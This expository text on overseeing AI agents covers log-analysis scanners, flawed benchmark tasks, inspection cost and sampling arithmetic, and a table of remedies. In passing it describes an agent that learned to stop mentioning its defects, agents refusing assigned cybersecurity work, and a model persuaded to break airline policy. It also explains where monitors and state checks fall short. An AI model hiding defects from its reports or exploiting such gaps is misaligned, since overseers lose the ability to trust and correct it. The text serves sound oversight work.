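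Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, recommend a procedure for finding such problems in large collections of logs:

1. Decide what the analysis is for.
2. Put the logs in a database and remove incomplete runs.
3. Read some of the logs.
4. Turn the general question into specific signs to look for.
5. Build a *scanner*, which is a program or AI model that searches for those signs.
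6. Compare the scanner's results with human labels.
7. Use the results to flag runs or to answer the original question.

The researchers followed these steps after agents scored unexpectedly badly on a cybersecurity test. They read the logs and found that some agents had refused to do the work. A search for words such as "sorry" missed refusals worded differently, so they built a scanner from a language model. Its refusal labels matched a researcher's almost perfectly on 400 samples, with an F1 of 0.998. Refusals are fairly easy to recognize, though, so a scanner for subtler faults may do much worse.

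Dubois and colleagues also advise reading a sample of the logs in which the scanner found nothing, since that is the only way to measure what it misses. They don't know how large the sample should be in general, or how quickly scanners become less reliable as logs get longer.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a pass-or-fail score, which is a very short description of a run, can leave out. Its case study is τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent must help a simulated customer while following an airline's policies.

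The researchers started with tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those that better agents failed more often than weaker ones. They gave two judge models the logs and the expected answers, then checked the tasks by hand. Half of the 50 tasks were flawed. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

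The main score was the share of tasks an agent could be expected to get right five times out of five. Removing the flawed tasks raised the average across 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of only 1.6% on the flawed tasks. But the judges had instructions to consider only failed runs, so they could not have found tasks that agents passed but should have failed. Removing such tasks would have lowered the scores.

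GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but in the logs, customers were also roughly four times as likely to persuade GPT-4 Turbo to break the airline's policy.

Log analysis has its own errors. GPT-5 found 92% of the tasks that the researchers' manual review had marked as flawed, but only 66% of its flags matched that review. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 96%, and 73% of its flags matched. Human reviewers also disagreed with each other. Amazon researchers who reviewed the tasks separately reached the same verdict on 41 of the 50, a kappa of about 0.64.

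A critic could say that this only moves the problem, since someone now has to check the judge that reads the logs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task, so even an imperfect judge adds useful evidence. That seems right for failures that someone has thought to look for, but it is less reassuring for other failures.

### Five questions to ask before relying on a description

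Let *p* be the chance that an output is defective given its description, *r* the chance that inspection would reveal the defect, *L* the cost of missing it and *c* the cost of inspecting. Inspection is worthwhile when:

p × r × L > c

In the earlier example with 10,000 outputs, opening an output whose description mentions no defect is worthwhile only if missing a defect is worse than doing about 47 inspections. If inspection reveals only 70% of defects, that threshold rises to about 67.

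Overseers rarely know these numbers exactly, but five questions can help them estimate *p*, *L* and *r*:

1. Did the describer know the question? A general summary may leave out the one detail the overseer needs. When Wu and colleagues gave their model a question at every step of summarizing a book, they judged that 29 of 100 questions could be answered correctly from the result, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. If the question is new, the overseer needs a new description made from the artifact, or the artifact itself.
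2. Does the describer gain from approval? If so, the overseer should give little weight to a description that mentions no problems. Ignoring it altogether would put the chance of a defect back at 5%, and inspection would be worthwhile once a miss was worse than 20 inspections.
3. Would the failure show in the text? A caption will probably reveal that an image is blank, but it may not reveal a misplaced label. Overseers can test this by giving the describer outputs with known defects and counting how many of each kind it mentions.
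4. How costly is a miss? If an agent is about to delete a database, someone should look even when a mistake is unlikely. For rare and serious incidents, Kirgis and colleagues advise analysts to concentrate on avoiding misses, because people can easily dismiss the few false alarms by hand.
5. Can the judge read the artifact? Many AI judges miss planted errors in images they can see, and opening the image achieves little if the judge can't use it. Overseers should first try the judge on artifacts with known errors. If it fails, they need a better judge, a human expert or a smaller piece of the artifact.

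The sales manager's chart is an easy case. The manager should open the file because the agent may gain from approval, its message could easily fail to mention a missing month, and anyone can count twelve bars in a few seconds.

### How many outputs to open

In the same example, an overseer who opens all 585 flagged outputs finds 300 of the 500 defects. Starting with the flagged outputs is efficient, but it leaves 200 defects among the 9,415 unflagged ones, and the overseer has no idea how many remain.

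A random sample of the unflagged outputs can provide an estimate. If a share *q* of them is defective, the chance of finding at least one defect in *n* random checks is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With *q* = 200/9,415, or 2.1%, the overseer needs 140 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one defect, and would find three on average in that many checks.

Suppose instead that the overseer makes 300 checks and finds no defects. If the true defect rate were 1%, a sample of that size would be clean only about 5% of the time, so the overseer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean checks gives a quick estimate of this upper limit. As many as 94 defects could still remain among the 9,415 outputs.

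These figures assume that the inspector notices every defect in the outputs they check. If the inspector notices only 70% of defects, the 140 checks must increase to 200, and 300 clean checks show only that the rate is below about 1.4%.

Random checks are better at measuring defects than at removing them. At the 2.1% rate, 300 checks would find about six of the 200 missed defects. An overseer who also opened every flagged output would inspect 885 outputs in total and find about 306 of the 500 defects. To catch most of the others, they would have to improve the descriptions or open many more outputs.

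The same sample can also show that descriptions are getting worse. In the earlier example of an agent that learned to stop mentioning most of its defects, 300 random checks of the unflagged outputs would have found about 14 defects on average instead of six.

Sampling is much less useful for rare, serious faults. If one output in 1,000 contains such a fault and the descriptions never mention it, an overseer needs about 3,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding one. Checking every output automatically, or inspecting every output of the riskiest kind, is usually better.

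### What different remedies catch

No single remedy catches every kind of failure:

| Remedy | Main cost | Catches best | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direct inspection | Time to inspect each sampled output | Common faults, including omissions | Rare faults and anything outside the sample |
| Links from claims to evidence | Time to open the links | False claims | Facts that the description leaves out |
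| Automatic state checks | Writing the checks, then very little per output | Wrong or missing changes that someone anticipated | Faults that nobody wrote a check for |
| Summaries for a stated question | Another pass over the artifact for each question | Omissions that bear on the question | Problems that nobody asks about |
| Escalation of warnings | Time to review each warning | Defects that the description mentions or hints at | Defects behind a reassuring description |

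Links work best when the reader can open them quickly. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool that divides a long agent run into labelled phases and shows a human reviewer excerpts from the log, with optional links to the full version. Links can also make the describer more accurate. Dubois and colleagues found that scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the log, and say that requiring them to cite the relevant passage reduces such errors. But links can only support claims the description makes, so they don't help when it omits something.

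One way to look for omissions is to decide what to check before reading anything. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) first gives a judge model only the agent's task and has it list the violations that could occur. The agent's own account therefore can't determine what goes on this list. The judge then uses tools to open individual steps of the run and cites the steps behind each finding. It may also investigate problems that it didn't list.

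*State checks* examine the files, records or settings an agent leaves behind. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) describes a system that takes a snapshot of the agent's environment before and after each run and records every tool call. The agents can't alter this evidence or see the rules the system will apply. Comparing the two snapshots can reveal a deleted file even if the agent doesn't mention it.

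Such checks are easy to repeat, but they cover only what their designers anticipated, and they can reject good work if the rules are too rigid. They are also a poor way to judge whether a page is cluttered or an argument is convincing.

Summarizing a long artifact to answer a specific question can take a lot of work. Wu and colleagues had to summarize the whole book again for every question. An overseer who asks the same few questions about every output can include them all in the first request, though very long lists of topics made captions worse in the CaptionQA tests.

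Escalation depends on the quality of the warnings, so a cautious describer can be worth its extra false alarms. Reviewers should open the artifact when they get a warning, because summarizing the first summary can't restore what it lost.

A company that produces thousands of sales charts could combine several of these remedies. A script could compare the months in each chart with those in the original spreadsheet, which would catch a missing August every time. Staff could open the charts that the script or the agent flags, along with a random sample of the rest. If the sample revealed a new kind of fault, such as sales totals inflated by duplicated rows, the company could add a check for it to the script.
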